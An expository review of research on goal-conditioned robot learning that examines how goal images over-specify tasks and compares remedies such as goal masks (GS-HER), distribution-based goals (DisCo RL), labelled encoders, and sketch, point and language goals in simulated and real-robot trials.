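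Policies that used these descriptions succeeded 41% of the time on average across 13 OGBench tasks without images, compared with 34% for the raw goal and 35% for the best of four other learned descriptions. They also beat the raw goal with two other learning algorithms, 39% to 33% and 23% to 20%. The method matched or beat the alternatives on five of the seven image-based tasks. It scored zero on the two button puzzles, where policies given the raw goal image scored 22% and 65%.

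Park and colleagues traced the zero scores to encoding the goal separately. The raw-image policies normally stack the two images so the network can compare them point by point. When the researchers encoded the raw images separately, those policies also scored zero. So compressing a goal can also remove details that the task requires.

A higher success rate alone does not show that a policy has learned to ignore anything. In a separate test on a puzzle where each button press switches several lights, Park and colleagues calculated the distances exactly, and the policy learned much faster with them. Every arrangement of lights still had its own description, so the distances kept all the information about the goal and helped by presenting it in a more useful form.

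A more direct test added random noise to the goals in three environments, and the learned descriptions were more robust to it than the raw goals. This is encouraging for small errors spread over the goal, but it may not extend to a displaced book, which looks just like a change a person might have asked for.

### Why the book gets through

The difference cue marks the book as relevant because the book has moved, and the control cue does so because the robot can push it. Combining the cues doesn't distinguish the book from the mug, which is also out of place and movable. The arm's pose usually meets both criteria too.

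Collecting more data about the desk would not solve this. A photographer with the same desk and the same picture might want the book crooked, as in the earlier catalogue shoot. The robot's recordings of its own random movements would be the same for both people, so a method that uses only the picture and those recordings must treat the book the same way for both. It will either disturb the woman's book for no reason or leave the photographer's book straight.

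Recordings of people at work are more informative, because people choose what to do. But a policy that learns from them to leave books alone has learned only what people usually want, so it will leave the books alone even for a photographer who wants them arranged as in the goal image.

### Getting the intention from a person

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) describes a fairly cheap way for people to supply the missing information. A person looks at pairs of images and answers simple questions, such as which image shows the door open wider or which is more brightly lit. For each factor $k$, the label is

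$$y_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_k(s_1) < f_k(s_2)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_k(s)$ is the true value of that factor in image $s$. The labels train an encoder to keep each factor in its own part of the embedding. This addresses the earlier problem of a number that mixes the mug's position with the brightness of the room.

The comparisons teach the encoder to tell the factors apart, but they don't establish which ones matter. For that, the user provides a list $\mathcal{I}$ of the relevant factors. The robot's reward for arriving in state $s_{t+1}$ is then

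$$r_t = -\lVert e_{\mathcal{I}}(s_{t+1}) - z_g\rVert^2,$$

where $e_{\mathcal{I}}$ is the part of the embedding that describes the listed factors and $z_g$ is the same part for the goal. This is a goal mask applied to a learned embedding. If the woman lists only the mug's position, the book and the lamp no longer affect the reward, provided the encoder has separated them properly.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated arm that pushed blocks, lifted objects and opened doors. Some scenes had one or two distractor blocks, and in some the lighting or colours changed randomly between attempts. The robot generally learned faster than with three earlier methods whose encoders were trained without labels, particularly in the more varied scenes.

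Measurements of the encoders suggest why. With three blocks on the table, the researchers took the encoder trained without labels and looked for the number in its embedding that best tracked each coordinate of one block. The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for the encoder trained with labels. The encoder trained without labels did track one coordinate of the gripper, with a correlation of 0.95, so distances in its embedding would change far more when the gripper moved than when the block did.

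The labelled method uses its embedding both to measure distances and to choose which goals the robot practises, and the choice of goals contributed more to the improvement. When the researchers kept an earlier method's practice goals and changed only the distance measure, performance rose slightly in the harder scenes but stayed below that of the full method. Much of the harm from irrelevant detail in these experiments therefore came from the robot practising goals that nobody would ever set.

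About 1,024 comparisons per task were generally enough, and nobody had to label the lighting or the gripper's position. The encoder still worked reasonably well when 5% of the labels were wrong, but less well at 10%. The researchers also trained an encoder on photographs of a real arm with five blocks under varied lighting. Its correlations with the blocks' positions were lower, ranging from 0.52 to 0.75. They left trials of the full method on a real robot for later work. They note that choosing the relevant factors may take expertise, and that a bad choice can slow learning or leave the robot "blinded" to parts of the world.

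In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) have a person describe the task in ordinary language instead of listing which details matter. A language model then decides which features of the scene are relevant, and the robot learns by imitation from a version of the scene that contains only those features. In simulated tasks, the resulting simplifications were similar to ones people designed by hand and took much less time to produce.

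This method filters the robot's view of the scene rather than a goal photograph, but the same selection could serve as a goal mask. The instruction "Put the mug on the coaster" doesn't mention the book or the lamp, so a language model would probably leave both out. The photographer would have to mention the book for the mask to include it. In a simulator that already lists every object separately, researchers can write the mask by hand.

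### Whether a better description of the goal helps

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) raises doubts about how much a robot gains from a better description of its goal. The study used simulated mazes, where a shortest-path search gives the distances that Park and colleagues' method has to estimate. The researchers replaced the learned description with the exact one and left the rest of the system unchanged. In nine comparisons, the exact description was clearly better twice, clearly worse once, and not clearly different in the other six.

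They then made the description worse on purpose. One version ranked distant goals in reverse order, which lowered the success rate by only five or six points, within the range of chance. The most extreme version gave each cell of the maze a random list of numbers, which identified the goal's cell but contained no information about how far away it was. The results for a four-legged robot in the large maze, with one of the two learning algorithms, were:

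| What the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned description of the goal | 32% |
| Exact description of the goal | 30% |
| Random code for the goal's cell | 32% |
| Random code for the robot's current cell, added to its observation | about 72% |
| Learned goal description, plus wave-like features of the robot's current coordinates | 84% |

The policy apparently needed little from the goal beyond a way to tell cells apart. It had trouble with the current state, a list of 29 numbers, only two of which give the robot's position. Adding a more distinctive code for that position more than doubled the success rate.

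This may also explain DAGR's success in the mazes, because DAGR mixes information about the current state into the description of the goal. In the version of this maze without images, DAGR raised the success rate from 28% to 82%, almost the same improvement as Sakib and colleagues got by re-encoding the robot's position. DAGR still reached 77% with only one chunk, where attention cannot favor one chunk over another and the difference term can have no effect.

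Even in the mazes, the finding depends on how the network combines the state and the goal. The policies in the table received the two joined end to end as one list. When Sakib and colleagues used attention to combine them throughout the system, success with the exact description rose to 63%, while the learned description reached only 36%. Accurate information about the goal was therefore useful once the network had a good way to use it. They tested no tasks with camera images, and the changes that helped in the mazes did not help in tasks where an arm moves objects.

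A more serious limit for over-specified goals is that every artificial description in the study depended only on the goal's cell. The exact, damaged and random versions all left out incidental details such as the position of the robot's legs. The experiments therefore compared ways of describing the relevant part of a goal, but did not test the effect of adding irrelevant parts.

In the large maze, the same learner succeeded in 16% of attempts with the raw goal observation, half as often as with the random code for the goal's cell. The code leaves out the legs, which could account for some of that difference. But it also replaces two position coordinates with 256 numbers, and the study's other results show that the way a position is represented to a policy can matter a great deal.

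## Simulation experiments that change what counts as success

In June 2026, Vélez García and colleagues tested whether irrelevant detail in a goal does harm by keeping the learner and its recordings the same and changing only what the goal demanded. Their simulated robots had lists of numbers as goals instead of photographs. When the goal was to match a whole list, the policies succeeded in 24.5% of attempts at moving objects, averaged over five learning algorithms. With a goal mask that picked out the relevant numbers, the average was 55.0%.

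### Training with a different mask each time

The tasks come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which made every goal an entire state so that researchers could train on any recordings without first deciding what matters in them. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that every goal is an entire state. But the official score for the object-moving tasks depends only on the objects and ignores the arm's pose, as *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) notes.

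In the simplest of these tasks, an arm moves one cube to a given place. The state has 28 numbers:

| What the numbers describe | How many | Needed for success? |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the arm's joints | 6 | No |
| Speeds of the arm's joints | 6 | No |
| Gripper's position, angle, opening and contact | 7 | No |
| Cube's position | 3 | Yes, to within 4 cm |
| Cube's orientation | 6 | No |

A policy trained on whole-state goals practises matching all 28, although its score depends on three.

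The remedy is called Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, or GS-HER. Ordinary hindsight relabelling treats a state that the robot reached as one exact goal, but the same state also belongs to many goal sets. If a recording ends with the cube in a corner and the gripper open above it, it demonstrates how to get the cube into the corner, how to open the gripper, and how to do both. A goal can cover only part of a state, as in the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but designers usually choose that part before training, and have to train a new policy if they change their minds. GS-HER instead makes the mask an input to the policy, and trains it like this:

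1. Take one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Choose a reference state $g$ from the recordings. When the learner is estimating how good a state or action is, $g$ is a later state from the same recording half the time, a random state from the whole collection 30% of the time, and the current state otherwise. When it is learning which action to take, $g$ is always a later state.
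3. Draw a random mask $q$. In 15% of cases every entry counts, and in another 15% a scattered selection does. The rest of the masks consist of one to four runs of neighbouring entries.
4. Replace the ignored entries of the current state and the reference state with learned placeholder values, and give the network both lists along with $q$. The network also receives the complete current state, because it can't steer the arm without knowing where the arm is.
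5. Count the next state $s'$ as a success if its average squared mismatch, over the $n_q$ entries that count, is within a tolerance $\epsilon_q$:

$$\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_i q_i\,(s'_i-g_i)^2 \le \epsilon_q.$$

6. Update the learner in its usual way.

If every entry of $q$ is 1, this is ordinary relabelling with an exact goal, except for the tolerance. After training, a user supplies a reference state and a mask suited to the task. *InterPrior* (2026) describes a similar use of random masks to train simulated human bodies to handle objects when given only part of the goal.

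Vélez García and colleagues compared GS-HER with whole-state goals and with goals that contained only the entries needed for the official score, which they picked by hand before training. They tested each with five learners. One imitates recorded actions, and another learns to distinguish states that come later in a recording from random ones. Two estimate how good states are, and one of these also rates individual actions. The fifth, which they built as a diagnostic tool, estimates how many steps remain until the goal. Network sizes, training schedules and other settings were the same for every kind of goal, and each score is an average over five training runs.

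### What changed when the goal demanded less

Averaging the published scores over the five learners gives these success rates:

| Task | Whole-state goals | GS-HER | Hand-picked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 32.4% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| One cube, noisier recordings | 56.6% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Two cubes | 2.2% | 33.2% | 37.0% |
| Two cubes, noisier recordings | 9.8% | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Cube, drawer, window and two buttons | 21.6% | 35.8% | 43.2% |
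| **All object tasks** | **24.5%** | **55.0%** | **60.6%** |
| PointMaze (two mazes) | 47.2% | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| AntMaze | 55.4% | 49.8% | 80.0% |

Hand-picked goals beat whole-state goals in all 25 pairings of an object task with a learner, and GS-HER did so in 24. PointMaze serves as a control because its robot is a ball whose state is just its position, so the goal contains nothing to ignore. Scores there hardly changed.

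An OGBench attempt ends as soon as the objects are in place, and the arm's pose doesn't affect the score. The low scores with whole-state goals therefore mean that the robots often failed to put the objects in place. The extra demands made them worse at the part of the goal that mattered. Because the attempt ends there, the scores don't measure whether a robot that placed the cube would have gone on to waste effort on its arm.

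The hand-picked goals make the cleaner comparison, because GS-HER also gives the learner practice at many different goals, which may itself help or hurt. This variety apparently helped the step-counting learner, which averaged 70.6% on the object tasks with GS-HER and 54.8% with hand-picked goals. The learner that rates individual actions averaged 55.2% with GS-HER and 74.0% with hand-picked goals.

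Even the hand-picked goals change both which states count as success and which numbers the network receives as its goal. The imitation learner helps separate these effects because it has no test of success, so only its input changed. Its average on the object tasks still rose from 10.8% to 45.2% with hand-picked goals, and to 38.8% with GS-HER. Irrelevant numbers in the goal can therefore impair a policy even if it isn't rewarded for matching them.

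GS-HER did slightly worse than whole-state goals in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a location in a maze. The robot's legs contribute most of the numbers in its state, and hand-picked goals helped a great deal, so ignoring the legs could have improved results considerably. One possible reason GS-HER didn't help is how it draws masks. Each run of neighbouring entries covers at least 15% of the list, so a run that includes the robot's two location coordinates nearly always includes other entries too. Vélez García and colleagues also tried masks that followed known physical groupings, such as an object's position or the robot's pose. These reached 68.0% in AntMaze, which fits this explanation. On the object tasks, both kinds of mask averaged 55.0%, so knowing the groupings brought no overall benefit there.

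The size of the gap also depends on how the learners were trained. To fit the work onto a single graphics card, Vélez García and colleagues used 200,000 updates on large batches of data, where the official OGBench runs used a million updates on smaller ones. For the learner that rates individual actions, this seems to have hurt whole-state goals badly:

| Task | Official run, whole-state goals | 2026 study, whole-state goals | 2026 study, GS-HER |
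|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 68% | 29% | 92% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 2% | 23% |
| Cube, drawer, window and two buttons | 51% | 12% | 29% |

On two of the three tasks, the official policy with whole-state goals did better than the new one with masks. The comparison within the 2026 study is fair, since every version had the same shortened training, but some of the handicap of whole-state goals may be slower learning that a longer run would overcome. The pattern also varies by learner. The one that rates only states scored 70% on the last task with whole-state goals, compared with 42% in the official run.

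### The robot's own body as incidental detail

Nineteen of the 28 numbers in the one-cube task describe the robot, and they don't matter to someone who wants the cube moved. They are also hard to match, because the arm is often moving in a goal state taken from the middle of a recording. To reproduce that state exactly, the robot must have all six joints at the right angles and speeds at the same moment the cube is in place.

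Vélez García and colleagues plotted the step-counting learner's estimate of the remaining distance during one successful attempt. After training on whole-state goals, the estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target. After training with GS-HER, and with a mask for the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached the target, much as it did with hand-picked goals. This is a single attempt, and the flat estimate can't have been completely useless, because the whole-state version of this learner solved that task 65% of the time. Its policy learns partly by copying recorded actions, which may have made up for a poor estimate.

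The hand-picked goals leave out both the arm and the cube's orientation, so these experiments can't separate the two effects. Hu and colleagues tested the arm's effect alone in a simulated pushing task with images. Their planner used the simulator's own physics instead of a learned world model, so its predictions were always correct, and they changed only the cost function. The goal image showed one of three objects moved by 10 cm, with no arm in view. Over 100 tasks, the planner brought the object to within 1 cm of its goal 16% of the time with the ordinary pixel cost function, and 95% of the time with one that ignored the arm's pixels. With the ordinary cost function, the planner tended to move the arm out of the picture instead of pushing the object.

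That gap is probably near the top of the range. In another of their simulated pushing tests, anything within 5 cm counted as success and the planners used learned models of the same robot. The planner with the pixel cost succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts, and the one that treated the arm separately succeeded in 92.

Neither study provides much evidence about cases like the book on the desk. Vélez García and colleagues' tasks have no distractors, since all the loose objects belong to the task. Their results show that a robot can perform worse when it has to match how its own body appears in the goal image, which is a different problem from moving objects unrelated to the task.

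### One policy, seven goal masks

A hand-picked goal can give nearly the best possible performance on one task but be useless for another. Vélez García and colleagues therefore tested whether a single policy trained with GS-HER could follow different masks without further training. They used the one-cube task with noisier recordings, where even the whole-state policy almost always moved the cube to the right place. The two policies each made 100 attempts at each kind of goal, with the same starting positions and reference states.

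| What the mask includes | Whole-state policy | GS-HER policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position (the official task) | 93% | 100% |
| Cube's angle on the table | 58% | 57% |
| Cube's position and angle | 52% | 29% |
| Cube's position in mid-air | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper's position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper's position and angle | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper's position, angle and opening | 59% | 85% |

The whole-state policy cannot take a mask as input, so it aims for the complete reference state even when only the gripper's position counts. The GS-HER policy did much better with the cube in mid-air and with all three gripper goals. In the desk example, the woman and the catalogue photographer could use the same policy and the same picture with different masks. However, the test was lenient because it counted a success if the robot met the goal at any moment. A gripper that swept through the right position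 without stopping would pass.

When the goal specified both the cube's position and its angle, GS-HER did far worse than the policy it was meant to improve on. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few suitable examples, or that the different masks interfere with one another during training. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the whole-state policy learned from the same recordings and succeeded 52% of the time. The way GS-HER draws its masks may again be part of the cause. Four other numbers lie between the cube's position and its angle in the list of 28, so masks made from runs of neighbouring entries will seldom include both and leave out those four.

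### Goals fitted to examples

DisCo RL, which Nasiriany and colleagues published in 2021, can express relations that a mask can't, such as the cup in front of the plate, because it replaces the goal state with a probability distribution over states. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability density at its current state, so it earns most in the states that the distribution favours. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the reward is

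$$r(s) = -\tfrac12\,(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

leaving out a constant. Here $\mu$ is the average successful state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each entry varies among successful states and which entries vary together.

An entry that varies independently of the others has a weight of one divided by its variance. Suppose that among the desks the woman would accept, the mug's position typically varies by 1 cm and the book's by 20 cm, which gives them weights of 1 and 1/400. A 10 cm error then lowers the reward by 50 points for the mug, but by only an eighth of a point for the book. When Nasiriany and colleagues fit a distribution to data, they also set every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ smaller than 0.25 to zero. With positions measured in centimetres, this removes the book from the reward, as a mask would.

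The entries of $\Sigma$ away from the diagonal can tell the robot to keep two things together. Suppose a cup belongs on a tray that could be anywhere along a counter. Among successful states the tray's position varies by about 20 cm, and the cup is always within about 1 cm of the tray's centre. If $c$ and $t$ are the distances in centimetres of the cup and the tray from their average positions, working out $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

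$$r = -\tfrac12\left[(c-t)^2 + \frac{t^2}{400}\right].$$

If the cup and the tray are both 20 cm to the right of their average positions, the reward is −0.5. If only the cup is 20 cm to the right, the reward is −200. This gives the robot a strong incentive to put the cup on the tray and hardly any incentive to move the tray. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) published videos with their paper that show a similar task, in which the robot has to put a red block into a sliding tray wherever the tray and the other blocks are.

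In principle, a goal distribution can represent any reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, because if its density is proportional to $e^{r(s)}$, its logarithm is $r(s)$ plus a constant. But that distribution may be too complicated to learn from. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it can't represent a task like moving an object to any one of four places. Nasiriany and colleagues used a mixture of four Gaussians for that task.

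A person supplies 30 to 50 examples of finished scenes, and the software estimates the covariance matrix by finding the distribution that makes them most probable. Unlike a single photograph, the examples show which details can vary, and those details receive little weight. The woman's examples would show the mug on the coaster with the book in different places, while the photographer's would show the book crooked in the same way every time. But the examples have to vary in everything that doesn't matter. If the lamp were on in all of them, it would receive a very large weight. Someone also has to arrange the scene dozens of times, which is a lot of work for a task as simple as placing a mug.

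The most relevant experiment used a simulated arm that had to put a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks. Nasiriany and colleagues compared DisCo RL with a learner that received the true reward and with VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognise successful states and uses its output as the reward. DisCo RL ended up about as close to the target as the learner with the true reward, and did better than VICE. VICE often failed to learn, possibly because it was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples.

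This comparison did not include a learner with a single exact goal, so it shows that a robot can learn to ignore three distractors but not how much they would otherwise have hurt its performance. Nasiriany and colleagues tested a learner with exact goals on longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box or attaching shelves to a pole, and DisCo RL completed many more of the steps. But DisCo RL also received each task in pieces, one object at a time, using 30 to 50 further examples per piece, while the exact-goal learner had to aim for the finished scene from the start. Nasiriany and colleagues expected the exact-goal learner to learn more slowly for that reason alone. DisCo RL's better result may therefore be due as much to dividing up the tasks as to the less demanding goals.

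### Why pictures are harder to mask

GS-HER works because each number in a simulator's list has a fixed meaning. The twentieth number in the one-cube task, for example, is always a coordinate of the cube. But a pixel may show the desk at one moment and the mug at the next, so ignoring a pixel is not the same as ignoring an object. Vélez García and colleagues did not test images, but they expect that their method would need a network that first separates the picture into objects, key points or other parts that a mask can switch on and off.

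OGBench offers image versions of its tasks, but they would be a weak test of the arm's effect because Park, Frans and colleagues made the arm transparent so that it would not hide the cubes.

DisCo RL has worked from images in one simple case, where the arm had to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 random 48-by-48-pixel images to summarise a scene in a short list of numbers, then fitted a Gaussian to the summaries of the example images. DisCo RL again did better than VICE and finished close to the learner with the true reward. However, the goal concerned the robot's own hand, which is the part of the picture that a robot usually needs to ignore. The Gaussian also had a separate variance for each number in the summary and no covariances, so it could ignore the book only if the network happened to describe the book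 and the mug with different numbers.

The robot's body is the easiest part of an image to mask. Hu and colleagues calculate which pixels it covers from its joint angles, a 3D model of its shape and the camera's position. A planner that ignores those pixels can improve its score by hiding an object behind the gripper. Hu and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice, but success in a simulated pick-and-place task rose from 8 to 14 attempts out of 20 when they added a second camera.

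A mug has no joint sensors, so software has to locate it in the camera image. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which a robot has to reach an object. At every step, the system marks the target's pixels in the current camera view, and the policy receives the marked image as its goal. This kind of mask identifies the target object but doesn't define which parts of a finished scene count toward success.

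In simulated tests with two arms, policies that used the markings reached the target in 99.9% of trials, including trials with objects absent from training. Policies given the target's exact position did almost as well, while those given a close-up picture of the target learned poorly. The reward and the test of success were the same throughout, so this experiment compares ways of telling a policy which object to reach, not goals that demand more or less. The close-up's poor results are still a reason for caution about blaming over-specification, because a close-up contains much less irrelevant detail than a picture of the whole scene.

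## Trials on real robots given photographs, sketches, points or words

A person can't delete the book's coordinates from a photograph, but she can give the robot a goal that specifies less. She can sketch the mug and the coaster without the book, click on the mug and then on its destination, or describe the task in words. Several research groups have tested physical robots on the same tasks with goals in more than one of these formats. If photographs hurt performance by specifying too much, robots should do better with the sparser formats. They did in two of the studies, though not necessarily for that reason.

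### Photographs and line drawings

Sundaresan and colleagues compared three policies that learned from the same collection of about 80,000 demonstrations. The robot had one arm on a wheeled base and moved cans, fruit and bags of chips around a counter with drawers. One policy, RT-1, followed written commands. The other two had identical architectures and took a picture as the goal. The photograph policy trained with the last frame of each demonstration as its goal, while the sketch policy trained with a mixture of goals that included line drawings of those frames. To avoid drawing 80,000 sketches, the researchers drew 500 by hand and used them to adapt a network that turns photographs into drawings. Their sketches showed the counter, the drawers and the relevant objects, but not the robot's arm.

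The trials covered six skills, with 15 scenarios each. For each scenario, the researchers prepared a written command, sketches and a goal photograph, rearranging the objects by hand to take the photograph. An operator set up the same starting scene for each policy. Position errors in the table are in pixels, and the last three columns give the share of attempts with what the researchers call excessive retrying.

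| Skill | Error: words | Error: sketch | Error: photograph | Retrying: words | Retrying: sketch | Retrying: photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
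| Knock an object over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Stand an object upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Move one object near another, with distractors | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 0.13 | 0.67 |

When a policy retried excessively, it kept grasping and replacing objects to bring the scene closer to the goal. The robot could not place things precisely enough for this to help, so the extra moves sometimes knocked objects off the table or undid progress. Over the six ordinary skills, the rates correspond to about 20 of 90 attempts for the photograph policy and 5 of 90 for the sketch policy. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the difference to the photograph policy "over-attending to pixel-level details". The sketch policy had a milder form of the same fault. In one attempt it kept shifting a bag of chips that was already in place and left it at the wrong angle.

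How these policies learn to stop may also contribute. The policies output a signal to end the attempt, and each demonstration ends on the frame used as its goal. The photograph policy may therefore have learned to stop only when the camera image is nearly identical to the goal photograph, which is unlikely when the goal scene was arranged by hand. A drawing never matches the camera image closely, so the sketch policy had to learn to stop at a looser match.

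The position errors were measured in the frame that an annotator picked as closest to the goal, so they don't include any damage the robot did by retrying afterwards. By that measure, the two picture policies were about equally accurate on the ordinary skills.

They differed much more with distractors present. The researchers reused the 15 scenarios for moving one object near another and added five to nine other objects to the counter. They kept the original goal photographs, which showed none of these objects, so the robot would have had to clear them away to match a photograph exactly. The photograph policy's position error roughly doubled, from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, and it retried excessively in two thirds of the attempts. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one attempt it took a blue Pepsi can instead of a blue bag of chips, and in another it took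 a bag of chips instead of a piece of fruit.

The sketches also left out the added objects. If an object is in view at the start of a demonstration and missing from the last frame, something has usually moved or hidden it, but a drawing can omit an object that is still there. The sketch policy's training data probably included many such omissions, because the camera images regularly showed an arm that the hand-drawn style left out.

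The sketch policy also had more varied training. For each demonstration, the software randomly supplied a line drawing, a coloured drawing, an image of the scene's edges or the unaltered photograph. The photograph policy was trained only on photographs. This variety alone could have made the sketch policy rely less on exact pixels, regardless of what the drawings left out. The sketch policy also accepted photographs as goals, so testing it with the original photographs in the cluttered scenes would have changed only the goal, not the network or its training.

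Sundaresan and colleagues varied how much detail the sketch policy's goals contained, in scenes without added distractors. Edge images, which keep far more of the scene than a line drawing, gave the smallest position errors. Loose freehand drawings gave the largest, at 7.21 pixels for moving one object near another, compared with 3.49 for sketches traced over a photograph. Each skill had only five trials per comparison, but the results suggest that extra detail does little harm when it agrees with the scene.

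### Clicked points on a pushing table

Bui and colleagues tested a much sparser goal. Their robot slid its gripper across a table to do one of three jobs: push a block to a given place, push two blocks together, or separate one block from a cluster. A person chose the job and clicked two points in the camera image, such as the block and its destination. The policy's goal was the job's label and the coordinates of the two points. A second policy received a photograph of the finished scene instead. Both learned from the same 550 demonstrations, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

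| Job | Blocks on the table | Trials per policy | Clicked points | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a place | 1 | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| | 5 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Push two blocks together | 2 | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| | 5 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| Separate a block | 3, in one cluster | 20 | 65% | 30% |
| | 6, in two clusters | 10 | 50% | 40% |

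Bui and colleagues suggest that the photograph policy is weak in clutter because of "over-attention" to the goal image, including any neighbouring blocks that the operator nudged while staging it. They did not test this hypothesis by comparing photographs in which the neighbours had moved with ones in which they had stayed put.

Their own results suggest that nudged neighbours explain only part of the photograph policy's deficit. With a single block on the table there were no neighbours to nudge, yet the policy still trailed by 25 percentage points. Its average deficit was 23 points in the three sets of 20 trials and 24 points in the five cluttered sets. If accidental shifts were the main problem, the deficit should have grown with the number of blocks. It grew when the task was to push two blocks together, but shrank when the task was to separate a block.

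Other differences between the formats could explain why the photograph policy did worse from the start. The points policy received a label for the job and the relevant positions as numbers. The photograph policy had to work out the job from the picture, find the block in two images and compare them, after training on only 550 examples. Even with one block, the photograph may still over-specify the goal, because it shows the block's final angle, which doesn't matter when the job is only to reach a place.

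A technique called classifier-free guidance may have made the photograph's details more influential. The policy produces a movement by refining random noise in small steps. At each step the software calculates one direction of refinement with the goal, $v_{\text{goal}}$, and one with a blank goal, $v_{\text{blank}}$, and combines them as

$$v = \gamma\,v_{\text{goal}} + (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{blank}}.$$

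Bui and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$ for the points policy, which gives $5v_{\text{goal}} - 4v_{\text{blank}}$ and exaggerates whatever difference the goal makes. They also used guidance with the photograph policy. If $\gamma$ was the same there, guidance exaggerated the effect of everything in the photograph, including any nudged neighbours.

### How much 10 or 20 trials can show

Physical trials take time, and small samples leave a lot of room for luck. When the robot had to separate a block from one cluster, the points policy succeeded 13 times in 20 and the photograph policy 6 times in 20. Suppose the goal format made no difference and the 19 successes fell at random among the 40 attempts. The probability that exactly $k$ of them would go to the points policy is

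$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{19-k}\bigg/\binom{40}{19}.$$

Luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6, in either direction, 5.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 16% for pushing a single block and 74% for pushing two blocks together. In the cluttered scenes, the widest gap was 7 successes against 4, and luck alone would produce a gap that large 37% of the time.

The results are stronger when combined. The points policy succeeded in 44 of 60 uncluttered attempts and the photograph policy in 30, a gap that would arise by luck about 1.5% of the time. In clutter the totals were 31 and 19 out of 50, a gap that would arise by luck about 3% of the time. The points policy was therefore probably better overall, but there are too few trials to tell whether clutter made the photograph policy's disadvantage worse. A study needs about 40 trials with each format to have a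 four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 40% and 70%.

The distractor result from the sketch study is more convincing. With distractors present, the policy retried excessively in 10 of 15 attempts when given photographs and 2 of 15 when given sketches, a difference that would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. The photograph policy retried excessively in 5 of 15 attempts without distractors, but an increase from 5 to 10 would arise by luck 14% of the time. The doubling of its position error is better evidence that distractors made the photograph policy worse.

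These calculations treat each trained policy as fixed. Training the same network again can produce a better or worse policy, so repeated attempts with one network don't show how much of a gap comes from the goal format rather than chance in training. The simulation study of goal masks reduced this problem by averaging over five runs.

### Unwanted demands or unfamiliar pictures

A mismatched photograph might also cause trouble for reasons other than over-specification. Adding seven objects to the counter but not to the photograph gives the network a pair of images unlike any it was trained on, as a change of lighting would. It may then act badly because it lacks relevant training, even if it has no tendency to make the counter match the photograph.

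Sundaresan and colleagues describe excessive retrying as an effort to match the goal exactly, but attribute the photograph policy's confusion in cluttered scenes to a "distribution shift", a change from the conditions in training. Either explanation could account for a robot picking up an extra can. A robot trying to match the photograph would pick up the can to remove it, and a confused robot might mistake it for the object it was supposed to move. Repeatedly putting the wrong object back down looks more like confusion, although a robot that couldn't finish clearing the counter might do the same.

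Distractors can also mislead robots that don't use photographs. In the trials by Myers and colleagues, nearby objects led some policies with written instructions to do a different task. New objects also don't always cause trouble for policies that use photographs. In *FoAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy both a goal picture and written instructions, then added objects to the scene while the robot worked. They report that the robot finished the task without difficulty, but give no success rate for this test.

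In the pushing study, nudging the neighbouring blocks is a less extreme change, because blocks sometimes move accidentally during demonstrations too. But each training photograph shows the blocks where that demonstration left them. In a test, the operator finishes the job, takes the photograph and then rebuilds the starting scene. Any block put back slightly out of place adds another mismatch between the photograph and the scene, one that no demonstrator produced.

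A trial with the mug and the book could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would take two goal photographs with the mug on the coaster. One would show the book 10 cm to the left of its actual position and the other 10 cm to the right. By symmetry, the two photographs should be about equally unfamiliar to the policy. The experimenter would then measure how far to the right the book moved during each attempt and compare the averages:

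$$D = \bar{x}_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{left}}.$$

If the robot moves the book to match each photograph, $D$ will be close to 20 cm. If unfamiliar pictures merely make it clumsy, it may still hit the book, but $D$ will average about zero. This measure works even if the mug never reaches the coaster, so it would show why the robot failed, which a success rate cannot.

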